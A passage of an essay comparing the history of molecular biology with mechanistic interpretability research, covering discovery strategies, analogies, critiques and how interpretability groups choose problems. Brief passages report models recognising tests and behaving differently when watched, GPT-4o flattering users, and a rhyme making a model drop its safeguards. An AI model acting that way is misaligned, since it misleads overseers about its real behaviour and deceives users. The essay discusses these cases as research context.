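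Even a feature that persists may change its function. When Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview before and after post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, it found that individual features often had different effects on behaviour afterwards. Changes in how active the features were did not clearly explain changes in behaviour. Searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour sometimes explained more. An account of a feature in one version of a model may therefore need retesting in the next.

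The evidence that methods recur is encouraging, but most of it comes from simple tasks and closely related models. The Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so comparing them is more like comparing strains of *E. coli* than comparing bacteria with guinea pigs. A result that held across networks with different architectures and training data would give researchers much better grounds for studying one model to learn about others.

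## What the seven cases share and where they differ

Philosophers, psychologists and scientists have proposed general accounts of how people make discoveries, often using molecular biology as an example. The seven cases differ enough from one another to be a reasonable test of these accounts.

| Case | Known at the start | Decisive tool | Role of theory | Main dead end | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
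| Phage genetics | phage multiplies quickly and leaves countable plaques | plaque counts | statistics separated two hypotheses | the search for a paradox beyond chemistry | base pairing gave a chemical account of copying |
| Double helix | bond lengths, base ratios, X-ray spacings | scale models and X-ray data | chemistry limited the possible structures | models with the phosphates inside | Franklin's objection and data |
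| Coding problem | four bases, twenty amino acids, a few protein sequences | counting arguments | did nearly all the work | codes designed to give the number 20 | the poly-U experiment |
| Transfer RNA | joining amino acids takes energy | cell extracts and radioactive amino acids | predicted the molecule, but reached the laboratory late | the search for adaptors three bases long | nobody could find them |
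| Messenger RNA | cells assemble proteins on ribosomes | heavy isotopes and a centrifuge | connected results that had seemed unrelated | the belief that each ribosome has its own template | a conversation, then a test with heavy ribosomes |
| Reading the code | cell extracts can make protein | extracts with synthetic RNA | little in the poly-U test, much in the phage crosses | RNAs in random order, which could not show the order within a codon | a binding test with single triplets |
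| Lac operon | lactose switches on several proteins together | mutants and cells with two copies of the genes | inferred the repressor before anyone isolated it | the belief that repressors control all operons | mutants in the arabinose genes |

Some of these entries are debatable. For transfer RNA, the main dead end could equally be the theory that protein-cutting enzymes run in reverse to make proteins. Whichever entries are chosen, the role of theory varies, from nearly all of the work on the coding problem to almost none of the poly-U experiment. The last column is more regular. Several dead ends were abandoned when someone outside the group pursuing them brought a new fact or objection, as Franklin, Nirenberg and Englesberg did, and people seldom escaped by doing more of the same work.

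### Three ways to propose a mechanism

Darden describes three strategies for proposing a mechanism. The broadest is to start with an abstract schema and fill in its roles. In the schema for natural selection, for example, something produces variants, the environment challenges them, and some benefit more than others. Immunologists explain antibodies with the same schema. The variants are immune cells, and those whose antibodies fit an invader multiply.

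The second strategy is to assemble a mechanism from known working parts, or modules. One module is reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported that *E. coli* seemed to produce extra mutations of the kind it currently needed, an idea close to the one Luria and Delbrück had rejected. They suggested that the cell might make varied RNAs, somehow monitor which worked, and use reverse transcriptase to copy the successful one back into DNA. Nobody found the monitoring step, and the enzyme turned out to play no part. Knowing about the enzyme had let biologists conceive of more mechanisms, but it did not show them which one was real.

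The third strategy, forward and backward chaining, needs neither a schema nor a module, only one known stage to reason from.

The double helix and the biochemists' route to transfer RNA both fit the pattern of chaining. In the double helix, the paired bases suggested how DNA is copied. The lac operon fits the reuse of modules, because Jacob had already found an inhibitor that keeps a phage dormant. Biologists later reused the idea of a repressor too readily when they assumed that an undiscovered repressor must control the arabinose genes.

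The long confusion over messenger RNA came from filling in a schema incorrectly. Watson's 1952 sketch correctly included a role for RNA between DNA and protein, but biologists assigned that role to ribosomal RNA. Darden also lists constraints on any mechanism, including where its parts are and how fast each stage runs, that can expose such a mistake. For example, the bacteria in the Paris experiments began making enzyme faster than stable ribosomal templates would have allowed.

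The fluctuation test and the poly-U experiment fit none of the three strategies well. Luria and Delbrück already had two hypotheses and needed a way to choose between them, and Matthaei tried each amino acid in turn. This is a limit of Darden's account more than an error in it, because she sets out to explain how people construct hypotheses and leaves testing to other work.

### Dividing a system into jobs and parts

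In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson (1993) describe two strategies they call decomposition and localisation. Decomposition means working out the smaller jobs that make up what a system does, and localisation means finding the parts that do them.

*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel 1997) describes how such research often proceeds. Scientists begin by assigning a whole function to one part, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he assigned articulate speech to an area at the front of the brain. They then learn from the account's shortcomings how to revise it. In 1874, Carl Wernicke divided language into several functions and assigned them to different areas. Later researchers often find that the parts also influence one another through feedback.

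Research on the ribosome followed this course closely. Biologists had thought that the ribosome both held the instructions and joined the amino acids, and they made progress when they separated the two functions. The lac operon includes feedback, since the permease lets in lactose, which switches on production of more permease.

Researchers can divide a system by its physical pieces or by its functions. Rabiza (2026) calls these structural and functional decomposition in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). The history of transfer RNA includes both. Zamecnik used a centrifuge to separate pieces whose functions nobody knew, while Crick described a function and predicted that some piece performed it.

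The double helix fits less well, because the discovery was the shape of a single molecule, and the molecule's function followed from that shape. The list of codons does not fit at all, because nobody could have worked out that CAC codes for histidine by dividing protein synthesis into smaller jobs.

Researchers can also go wrong by deciding in advance what jobs the parts do. Bechtel discusses the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. Two arms on a spindle swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage then partly closes the steam valve. A programmer designing a controller might write separate steps to measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction. The governor has no parts that correspond to these steps. Its parts do have distinct jobs, but researchers have to study the device to learn what those jobs are. The same was true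 of the network that learned modular addition, since few people would have listed "find a cosine" among the steps of adding two whole numbers.

Damage can also mislead researchers looking for separate parts. If one patient loses one ability but keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse, neuropsychologists may infer that the brain uses separate pathways for the two abilities. But damaging a single artificial network has produced the same pattern. Bechtel replies that different regions of such a network may still do different jobs. That is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the pathways are separate. The same caution applies to ablation in language models.

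Bechtel and Richardson accept that their strategies can fail, because both strategies assume that a system divides into fairly distinct parts at several levels, and some systems may not. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that neuroscience already has good explanations that use neither strategy. They conclude that philosophers must either widen the definition of a mechanistic explanation or accept that biology has other kinds. None of the seven cases avoids both strategies, but all seven concern molecules that biochemists could separate in a test tube, so they are poor evidence about systems whose parts interact more heavily.

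### Strong inference

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, asked why some sciences advance so much faster than others. Platt was a biophysicist in Chicago, and his leading examples of fast sciences were molecular biology and high-energy physics. He thought the main cause was a routine that researchers in these fields followed regularly and explicitly:

1. List several hypotheses that could explain the phenomenon.
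2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them.
3. Carry it out so that the result is clear.
4. Divide what remains into more specific hypotheses and start again.

Platt reported that on any given morning the blackboards of Crick or Brenner would probably show a new result at the top, two or three possible explanations below it, and then experiments to choose between them. He also quoted Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that cells could make proteins in only about five ways, not 50, and that a few experiments would distinguish them. If each experiment eliminates half the candidates, five candidates require only three experiments and 50 require only six.

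Listing rival hypotheses also makes it easier to give one up, a point Platt took from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin. People who have only one hypothesis grow fond of it and start forcing the facts to fit.

Meselson and Stahl's test of how DNA copies itself, one of Platt's examples, fits this routine very well. So do the fluctuation test, the experiment with heavy ribosomes and the crosses that identified the lac operator. In each, the researchers knew beforehand which result would count against which hypothesis.

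O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, make eight criticisms of the method, and the seven cases support at least two. One is that nobody can list all the possible hypotheses. Szilard spoke in 1958, two years before Brenner and Crick recognised messenger RNA, and most lists of hypotheses from that year would have omitted it. If the right answer isn't on the list, someone who eliminates all the hypotheses but one will end up believing a wrong one.

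The other criticism is that an experiment always tests the assumptions behind its method along with the hypothesis, which philosophers call the Quine–Duhem thesis. When poly-A seemed to produce no radioactive protein in Nirenberg's extract, a strict reading would have ruled out the hypothesis that AAA specifies an amino acid. In fact AAA specifies lysine, and the mistake was to assume that any protein would clump together in the acid used to collect it.

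O'Donohue and Buchanan also object that Platt never showed that successful sciences use his method more than others do. Platt admitted that one can find crucial experiments in every field, so his case depended on how regularly molecular biologists used them, and he offered only impressions of that. In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Dunbar reports on a year he spent in four leading American molecular biology laboratories, recording their weekly meetings. At four meetings of one laboratory, researchers reported results for 70 experimental conditions. They had made no prediction for 30 of these, and 18 of the other 40 results surprised them. Evidence from one laboratory decades later cannot settle how people worked in 1960, but the researchers there evidently did a great deal of work that did not involve choosing between listed hypotheses. The discovery that leucine attaches to a small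 RNA did not come from such a choice either.

The double helix is also a poor fit, because Watson and Crick weighed many facts together. *Bayesian history of science* estimates how probable each of their four successive models was in the light of several kinds of evidence. The method multiplies odds. With invented numbers, suppose the double helix starts at odds of 1 to 10 against an earlier model. If the base ratios, the symmetry and the water content are each four times as likely on the double helix, the odds become

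(4 × 4 × 4) / 10 = 6.4

to 1 in its favour, although no single fact was decisive. The estimates themselves deserve less trust than the general point. The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, and someone who already knew which model was right assigned the probabilities by hand.

Platt's article has defenders. *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* recommends it to young scientists, and its author gives a copy to every new member of the laboratory. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* calls it an inspirational tract that both critics and followers have taken too seriously. This seems right. Platt's routine is excellent advice for people who already have good rival hypotheses, but it offers little help in finding them. Platt also warned that a calculation that agrees with experiment to five decimal places excludes most rivals, but a rough agreement may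 be a trap. The coding theorists could have used this warning, because the number 20 was such a trap.

### What hindsight leaves out

Darden calls her strategies "compiled hindsight" and does not claim that the scientists used them, so her account doesn't require Zamecnik to have thought of himself as chaining backwards. But this also makes the strategies' good fit with past discoveries weak evidence that they help. To show that they help, we would need to know how often people used them and failed.

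Histories of successful research seldom record how many groups tried each strategy and failed. Suppose 200 groups pursue an elegant guess and 5 per cent succeed, while 20 groups work through careful experiments and 25 per cent succeed. A historian who studies only the successes will find ten groups that guessed and five that worked carefully. Guessing will look like the better strategy, although a careful group was five times as likely to succeed.

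A partial remedy is to compare a success with a failure by the same person using much the same method. Pauling built models from chemistry for both the alpha helix and DNA, but for DNA he overlooked the molecule's acidity. Delbrück looked for the simplest organism when he studied genetics and again when he studied the senses, but the fungus he chose for the senses had no nerve cells. Crick reasoned from very few facts to both the adaptor and the comma-free code, but nothing in the chemistry of the cell required exactly 20 meaningful triplets. In each pair, the method suited the first problem better than the second. If we studied only the successes, we would recommend all three methods without noting the conditions they depend on.

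The surviving recollections are also uneven. Many of the best-known ones come from Crick, Watson and Brenner, so their guesses and conversations are unusually well documented. Zamecnik wrote a history from the bench side, *An Historical Account of Protein Synthesis, with Current Overtones*, but three years of checking that amino acids had formed the right bonds make a less memorable story than a sudden realization in a Cambridge college. Rheinberger describes research on protein synthesis as a collective effort across several disciplines, which any one person's memoir will tend to understate.

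Even honest witnesses can misremember how a discovery happened. Dunbar was recording one laboratory when it worked out that an autoimmune disease had two separate mechanisms behind it, where everyone had assumed one. Several people contributed steps of the argument. One week, one month, three months and nine months later, Dunbar asked the researcher whose project it was how the discovery had happened. The researcher never recalled the analogies that had come up or that the group had reasoned it out together.

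### Near and distant analogies

Dunbar's main interest was analogy, and he counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. Forty compared something with another case in the same organism and 57 with a different organism. Only two came from outside biology, and the speakers used both to explain a point, as when a researcher compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare. All the analogies people used to form a hypothesis, or to design or repair an experiment, came from biology. Famous stories about discovery, by contrast, often involve a comparison with something remote, such as an atom with the solar system.

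In *Analogies Out of the Blue*, Saner and Schunn (1999) found something similar when they compared five of psychologists' laboratory meetings with three formal talks. Speakers at the talks used 71 per cent of their distant analogies to support an argument, but nobody at the meetings used one that way. There were only about seven distant analogies in each setting, and the talks and meetings concerned different projects. Still, the result suggests that scientists often add distant analogies when they present a finding, and that historians may then mistake them for its source. A possible example, given by Darden, is Crick's later comparison of the ribosome to the reading head of a tape recorder. There is no evidence that this comparison helped anyone discover what ribosomes do.

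Dunbar's evidence suggests that comparing molecular biology with interpretability, a very distant analogy, is more likely to help people explain interpretability than to help them come up with their next experiment. Luria's slot machine may be a counterexample, though that story was also told after the event. Dunbar studied meetings about projects already under way, and people may draw on more distant comparisons when they decide what to work on.

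Interpretability researchers could benefit from paying more attention to nearby analogies. Biologists made more than half of the comparisons with other organisms by searching databases for genes with similar sequences. The matches gave them a guess about what a gene does and methods for studying it. A collection of known neural network circuits, searchable by structure, might do the same for interpretability researchers.

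Two of Dunbar's other findings also fit the seven cases. Researchers discussed surprises far more than expected results (176 exchanges versus 23). When one researcher drew 11 conclusions from his data, colleagues limited, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. The surprises that pointed to messenger RNA came from Oak Ridge, Moscow and Paris, so no single laboratory meeting could have covered them all.

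### Philosophers on interpretability

Several philosophers have applied these accounts to neural networks. Rabiza adds a third step, recomposition, to decomposition and localisation. In this step, researchers use what they have learned about the parts to build a working model of the whole. His example from image recognition is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a circuit that researchers took apart and rebuilt by hand. The description fits, but he wrote it after the researchers had finished the work, so it has the weakness of hindsight, as Darden's does.

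*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* gives researchers something more definite to check by distinguishing behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer. The distinction matters for the Clock and Pizza accounts of modular addition. Both give the right answers, but halfway through the calculation Clock predicts a point on the circle and Pizza predicts a point inside it.

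In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams and colleagues object to the common contrast between studying a network's mechanisms and studying its behaviour. Philosophers of mechanism hold that discovery usually begins with a careful description of the phenomenon, and that unusual cases and breakdowns can suggest how it works. The history supports this view. Monod's work began with bacteria that stopped growing for a while after using up one sugar and before starting on another, and Zhong and colleagues recognised the Pizza method partly by the inputs on which it gave weaker answers.

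Williams and colleagues also answer critics who want proof that philosophy helps. Their best example is research on introspection. Early studies tested only whether language models described themselves accurately. Philosophers pointed out that a model could do this by inference from what it had learned about similar systems, without direct access to its own states. One of them, Robert Long, proposed tests to distinguish inference from direct access, which led to a joint experiment with interpretability researchers. It tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs.

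This is good evidence that a philosophical distinction can change an experiment, but the distinction came from the philosophy of mind. Williams and colleagues mention Darden's discovery strategies only briefly, suggesting that the strategies could help researchers understand their own methods and perhaps inspire new ones. They give no example of an interpretability researcher using these strategies to find a mechanism.

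## Where the comparison between cells and neural networks fails

Between 1940 and 1966, molecular biologists could not see most of the parts they were looking for, their experiments took days or months, and the organisms they studied shared much of their machinery. Researchers who study neural networks work under different conditions, so a strategy that worked in 1955 may be more or less useful now.

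### Complete records and cheap experiments

Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, and only for a limited number of stimuli. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers often record every neuron in an artificial network as it responds to millions of inputs. The recordings contain no noise, and researchers can return to the same neurons for more. According to the blog Nintil, a network's units are also all much alike, whereas the molecules in a cell differ greatly, and cells behave differently in a dish than in an organ.

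These advantages make it less valuable to infer hidden parts from indirect evidence. Jacob and Monod deduced from mutants that the lac repressor existed, because nobody could isolate it until 1966. An interpretability researcher can observe every part of an intact network as it runs, and remove parts mainly to check conclusions drawn from those observations.

Theory is also less useful as a substitute for experiment in interpretability. Nintil quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that clockmakers needed explanations to guide their search for better designs because each new clock took months or years to build and test, whereas AI developers can try an enormous number of possibilities and keep what works. The RNA Tie Club theorised for years partly because its members could not test their proposed codes directly. Interpretability researchers usually can test their ideas directly,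 though they still need theory to decide which of billions of numbers to combine and measure.

When experiments are easy to run, researchers also get more false leads. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for an effect on some behaviour, 20 of them have one, and chance produces an apparent effect in 1 per cent of the others. The researcher will find the 20 real effects and about 100 spurious ones, so about five out of six findings will be wrong. The researcher can check the findings by repeating the test on new inputs, which is also easy.

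### Models that change and models that notice

The phage group could work on the same seven strains for decades, but AI companies soon replace their models. Anthropic published its steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and was reporting on Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026. If an analysis takes five months and the company replaces the model after six, the findings describe the current model for only one month, unless they also hold for the next one. This makes methods that researchers can quickly repeat on a new model more useful than detailed maps of one network. Turnover matters less to researchers who want to know how language models in general store facts, as long as new models store them the same way old ones did.

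Networks also lack the common ancestry that helped the genetic code carry over between species, so any similarity between separately trained networks must come from their data, tasks, architectures or training methods. Simon and colleagues note that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and that as language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. But how much convergence researchers find depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

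Networks with similar abilities may also differ inside. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah noted that convergent evolution usually refers to shared abilities, such as echolocation. A feature found in two networks is more like a chemical that two species independently came to use, and a circuit found in both is like a mutation that arose twice. The evidence so far fits this distinction, since methods recur more reliably than the parts that carry them out. Researchers who find a circuit in one model should therefore expect to search for its parts again in the next.

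Bacteria respond to laboratory conditions, but they can't recognise that they are being tested, as a language model sometimes can. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed its representations of being tested. Biochemists had a related worry, that a cell extract might not work as a living cell does, but they could check their results against living cells. Developers want to know how a model will behave in rare and dangerous situations before those situations arise, and until then they can observe its behaviour only in tests. This makes evidence from inside the network more valuable, but also harder to confirm, because developers can check it only against behaviour in those tests.

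### A broken radio

Some biologists have doubted that their field's usual methods work well even on cells. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) wrote that biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, yet the models that had once seemed to explain everything were failing. He followed a teacher's advice to try a method on a problem with a known solution, and imagined biologists repairing a transistor radio, which has about a hundred components.

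Biologists studying a radio would buy many identical working ones and sort the components by shape and colour. Then they would remove the components one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios to see what damage stopped the music. One laboratory would find that a long metal rod was essential and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that worked without the rod but needed an object made of graphite. The laboratories would argue until someone found the switch that determines whether the radio uses the rod or the graphite object.

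With a complete catalogue of this kind, the biologists could replace a component that had visibly burned out. They would probably fail if the components were intact but wrongly tuned. For example, a simple radio selects a station with a coil and a capacitor, which respond most strongly at the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC)),

where L is the coil's inductance and C the capacitor's capacitance. With L at 200 microhenries and C at 127 picofarads, f is about 1,000 kilohertz. If C drifts to 150 picofarads, f falls to about 919 kilohertz and the station is lost, although every component looks the same and is still connected to the same neighbours.

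Lazebnik thought language explained why an engineer could repair the radio and a biologist could not. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules, gives the value of each component, and lets an engineer recognise familiar modules such as amplifiers. Biologists drew arrows between proteins and wrote vaguely about the "balance" between them. He urged them to adopt a formal, quantitative language of their own.

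This criticism applies better to catalogues of parts than to the best work of the 1940s to 1960s. The fluctuation test and the argument from three insertions were quantitative, and they worked because they concerned a few well-chosen quantities. Interpretability researchers already have an exact quantitative description of every network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this a reversal of the usual order in science. Natural scientists look for mathematics to describe what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers start with the mathematics and do experiments to understand it. But interpretability researchers lack something like the engineer's amplifier, a module that recurs in many circuits and has a few measurable properties. Induction heads may be the nearest equivalent.

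Lazebnik also admitted that his own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram. A good general language did not make up for the missing information about that radio.

### Looking for Donkey Kong in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned the joke into an experiment. They studied the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow to play the games, so they ran only the start of each. They then applied common neuroscience methods to the simulated chip.

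| Method | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disable each transistor in turn | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped one or two | transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and none specialises in a game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few seemed strongly tuned to brightness | the five examples shown had no direct connection with brightness |
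| Look for correlations among 64 transistors | most pairs were nearly independent, but the whole group was not | simple interactions can produce this pattern |
| Average the activity in each region | regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings | the rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | in Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) did not seem to affect the other registers | it does affect them |
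| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | some patterns followed the chip's clock and its read–write signal | these signals are real but do not explain how the chip computes |

A student of electrical engineering would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts needed to carry it out, for example to add two stored numbers. It then repeats this cycle with the next instruction. None of the analyses revealed the cycle, even though Jonas and Kording had complete data and could disable any part of the chip.

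They could recognise the failure only because they already knew how the chip worked. Many of the results looked like published findings about brains, and a neuroscientist who found such strong tuning in a real neuron might well have taken it as a clue to the neuron's function. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas said the beauty of the chip was that people understand it at every level. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* also describes this prior knowledge as crucial to the experiment.

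Jonas and Kording's experiment is less damaging to biology's methods than it first appears. The three video games were a poor choice of behaviours to study because each uses much of the chip at once. They acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Jacob and Monod, by contrast, studied how cells respond to one sugar, and built cells in which rival hypotheses predicted different results.

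The chip is also a general-purpose machine. The differences between Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the programs it reads from memory, so we shouldn't expect to find them in its transistors. A neural network's weights, by contrast, contain what it has learned, and removing part of the network can remove a particular ability. However, engineers designed the chip as a hierarchy of modules, and Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether brains have one. Nobody knows whether neural networks have one either, and if they don't, methods that fail on the chip may do even worse on them.

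Interpretability researchers can copy the best part of the experiment by testing their methods on networks whose structure they know. Earlier tests of this kind mostly used toy models with artificial tasks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes 35 models that process ordinary language but in which only a fixed number of neurons can fire at a time. The output of the neuron layer is therefore a sum of known contributions, and researchers can check whether a sparse autoencoder or transcoder recovers them. Failure would be a reason to distrust a method, but a method that passes could still fail on an ordinary network, which may not divide so cleanly.

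### Complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the search for mechanisms itself. They argue that large networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not forecast by following molecules. In such systems, they say, countless weak interactions produce behaviour that no small set of parts explains. As evidence that organisation matters more than individual components, they point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

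They also argue that leading models are probably too large for a short explanation to capture their behaviour. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person could easily grasp might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation must also leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie.

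Critics also cite interpretability methods that disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier, but a 2020 paper found that some maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the parts the team identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

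In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that networks should be easier to understand than organisms because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on organisms. This argument is incomplete, because people designed the training procedure but not the result, and a deterministic system can still be too complicated to explain. Potts is more persuasive when he urges critics to judge interpretability claim by claim. He also gives examples of interpretability research leading to better models, such as new architectures that drew on the discovery of induction heads.

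The history of biology provides a better answer to the argument from size. A table of 64 codons and a short account of the ribosome explain how *E. coli* turns any of its protein-coding genes into protein, even though no paragraph could say what all its DNA does. A short explanation can therefore cover a process that runs throughout a system without describing everything in it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument does not settle whether neural networks have processes this general, which is an empirical question. The evidence from removing layers is also weaker than it looks, because self-repair can hide the loss of an important part.

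Their argument about unusual cases is stronger, but it also counts against their proposal. They recommend starting from the top, with patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers can identify, strengthen or suppress. A pattern that summarises a thousand neurons may hide even more exceptions than a circuit does. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its actual environment. However, a model that recognises a trial run may behave differently in real use, which would make the trial a poor basis for prediction.

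Potts concedes that, as of August 2025, interpretability had no clear success in safety. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI found the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used circuit analysis. Anthropic's steering experiment later that year came closer to what Potts wanted, though steering along a direction resembles Hendrycks and Hiscott's approach more than it resembles circuit tracing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model chose one token, whereas a harmful plan might unfold over thousands.

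### Brains instead of genes

Neuroscience is a more obvious comparison than molecular biology, and interpretability researchers already share many of its methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that a linear probe is essentially the same as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use to read information from brain scans. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes the study of circuits in networks as a sort of connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. Olah once doubted that the resemblance was deep, but he changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains.

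Hu and colleagues draw five principles from the history of neuroscience:

1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. Anyone who had looked only for selective neurons would have missed it.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. Researchers can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from many visual areas, but only some of these areas predict how the person will classify it.
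3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. Experiments that disturbed face-selective regions of the brain showed that these regions contribute to recognising faces, but not what they compute.
4. Find out how the roles depend on one another. The two halves of a mouse's motor-planning area, for example, can each restore the other.
5. Look for what stays the same, and then reconsider the unit. Subspaces, which recur across sparse autoencoders more reliably than individual features do, may be the better unit.

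They also warn that, for all five, the results depend on how one measures. For example, the outcome of a patching experiment can change with how researchers corrupt the input or score the output.

The principles would have been useful to biologists too, since the second is meant to prevent mistakes like their assumption that ribosomal RNA was the template. But the principles are mainly about what to conclude from an experiment. They are less helpful for choosing a problem, and neuroscience has no completed success comparable to the genetic code that could teach researchers how to choose one. As Jonas and Kording point out, specialists still disagree about how to divide the brain into areas. Many of neuroscience's techniques exist because brains are hard to record, which isn't a problem with networks. Interpretability researchers therefore have more to gain from neuroscience's standards of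 inference than from its instruments.

### Gases instead of organisms

Physicists often ignore a system's parts altogether. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its pressure and temperature obey simple laws. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) recommends looking for similar regularities in language models, in the hope of eventually finding something like a second law of thermodynamics for them.

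Simon and colleagues describe several such regularities, the best known of which are scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the error falls as a power of the network's size, so that

error = a / Nᵅ,

where N is the number of parameters and a and α are constants. If α were 0.1, doubling the size would reduce the error by about 7 per cent, and halving the error would take a network 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as large. Similar laws hold for the amounts of data and computation. Engineers can use them to plan, but nobody can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and architecture.

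Theorists understand another regularity better. During training, the weights move downhill on the loss, and the sharpness s measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. Suppose the loss along that direction is sx²/2, where x is the distance from the lowest point. A training step with learning rate η changes x to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x.

With a learning rate η = 0.1 and sharpness s = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x shrinks. With s = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x swings back and forth more and more widely. The boundary is s = 2/η = 20. When researchers trained several kinds of network using all the training data at each step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Because the real loss is not a simple parabola, the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness near the boundary.

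This is a precise prediction about very different networks, and nobody had to identify any features to make it. But it describes training in general, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular model will lie. Averages can also hide rare failures. If a model's error is 10 units worse on one token in a million, its average error rises by only 0.00001 units. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* objected that a one-sentence rhyme can sometimes make a leading model drop its safeguards, and that a measure averaged over millions of parameters would miss this. The post's author replied that features and circuits are useful too, and that other approaches deserve more recognition. Simon and colleagues likewise expect AI to need its own physics, biology and psychology.

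### How to tell which comparison helps

These comparisons lead to different predictions. If molecular biology is the best guide, mechanisms that researchers find in one model should help them explain the next, and each explanation should take less work than the last. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, adding more parts to an explanation should soon stop improving its predictions of how a model behaves on unusual inputs. If the physicists' approach is enough for safety, a few large-scale measurements should predict how often a new model will misbehave, without anyone examining its features. Neuroscience would be the better guide if patterns across populations of neurons predicted behaviour that no manageable set of individual parts could.

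Researchers could test these predictions against one another. They could train a model to have several hidden behaviours, some rare, and give teams using each approach the same amount of time and computing power. Each team would predict how the model would behave on unfamiliar inputs and after specified changes to its weights. The teams would then do the same for a second model with a different architecture, which would show how much of their work carried over. As in the microprocessor experiment, the organisers would know at least part of the answer. Each approach would need several teams, because otherwise a skilled team could make a poor approach look good.

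One such contest could not settle the question for every purpose. Theorists have helped engineers choose learning rates without knowing any circuits, but nobody could have discovered from a scaling law that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it begins a line. Counting how often successful papers mention biology, neuroscience or physics would also be a mistake, because researchers often add a comparison after they have made the discovery. Better evidence would be a record, written before the experiment, of what the comparison led them to try.

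## How interpretability programs choose what to work on

Many interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but the main groups now disagree about whether to keep trying. Google DeepMind's team gave this up as its main goal in 2025, and Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. Prominent researchers at OpenAI and Goodfire still think it is worth pursuing. The field is small enough for a few teams' choices to matter. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time.

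### Goals, proxies and two-week checks

Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind published its "pragmatic" program in December 2025. A project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help make very advanced AI safe, such as stopping future models from recognising tests. Those models do not exist yet, so the researchers cannot measure success directly. They instead choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models and which should track the goal. The proxy task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do.

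They then try the simplest methods first. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow. A very simple method worked in that experiment, and Nanda says the long effort at near-complete reverse-engineering was useless for it.

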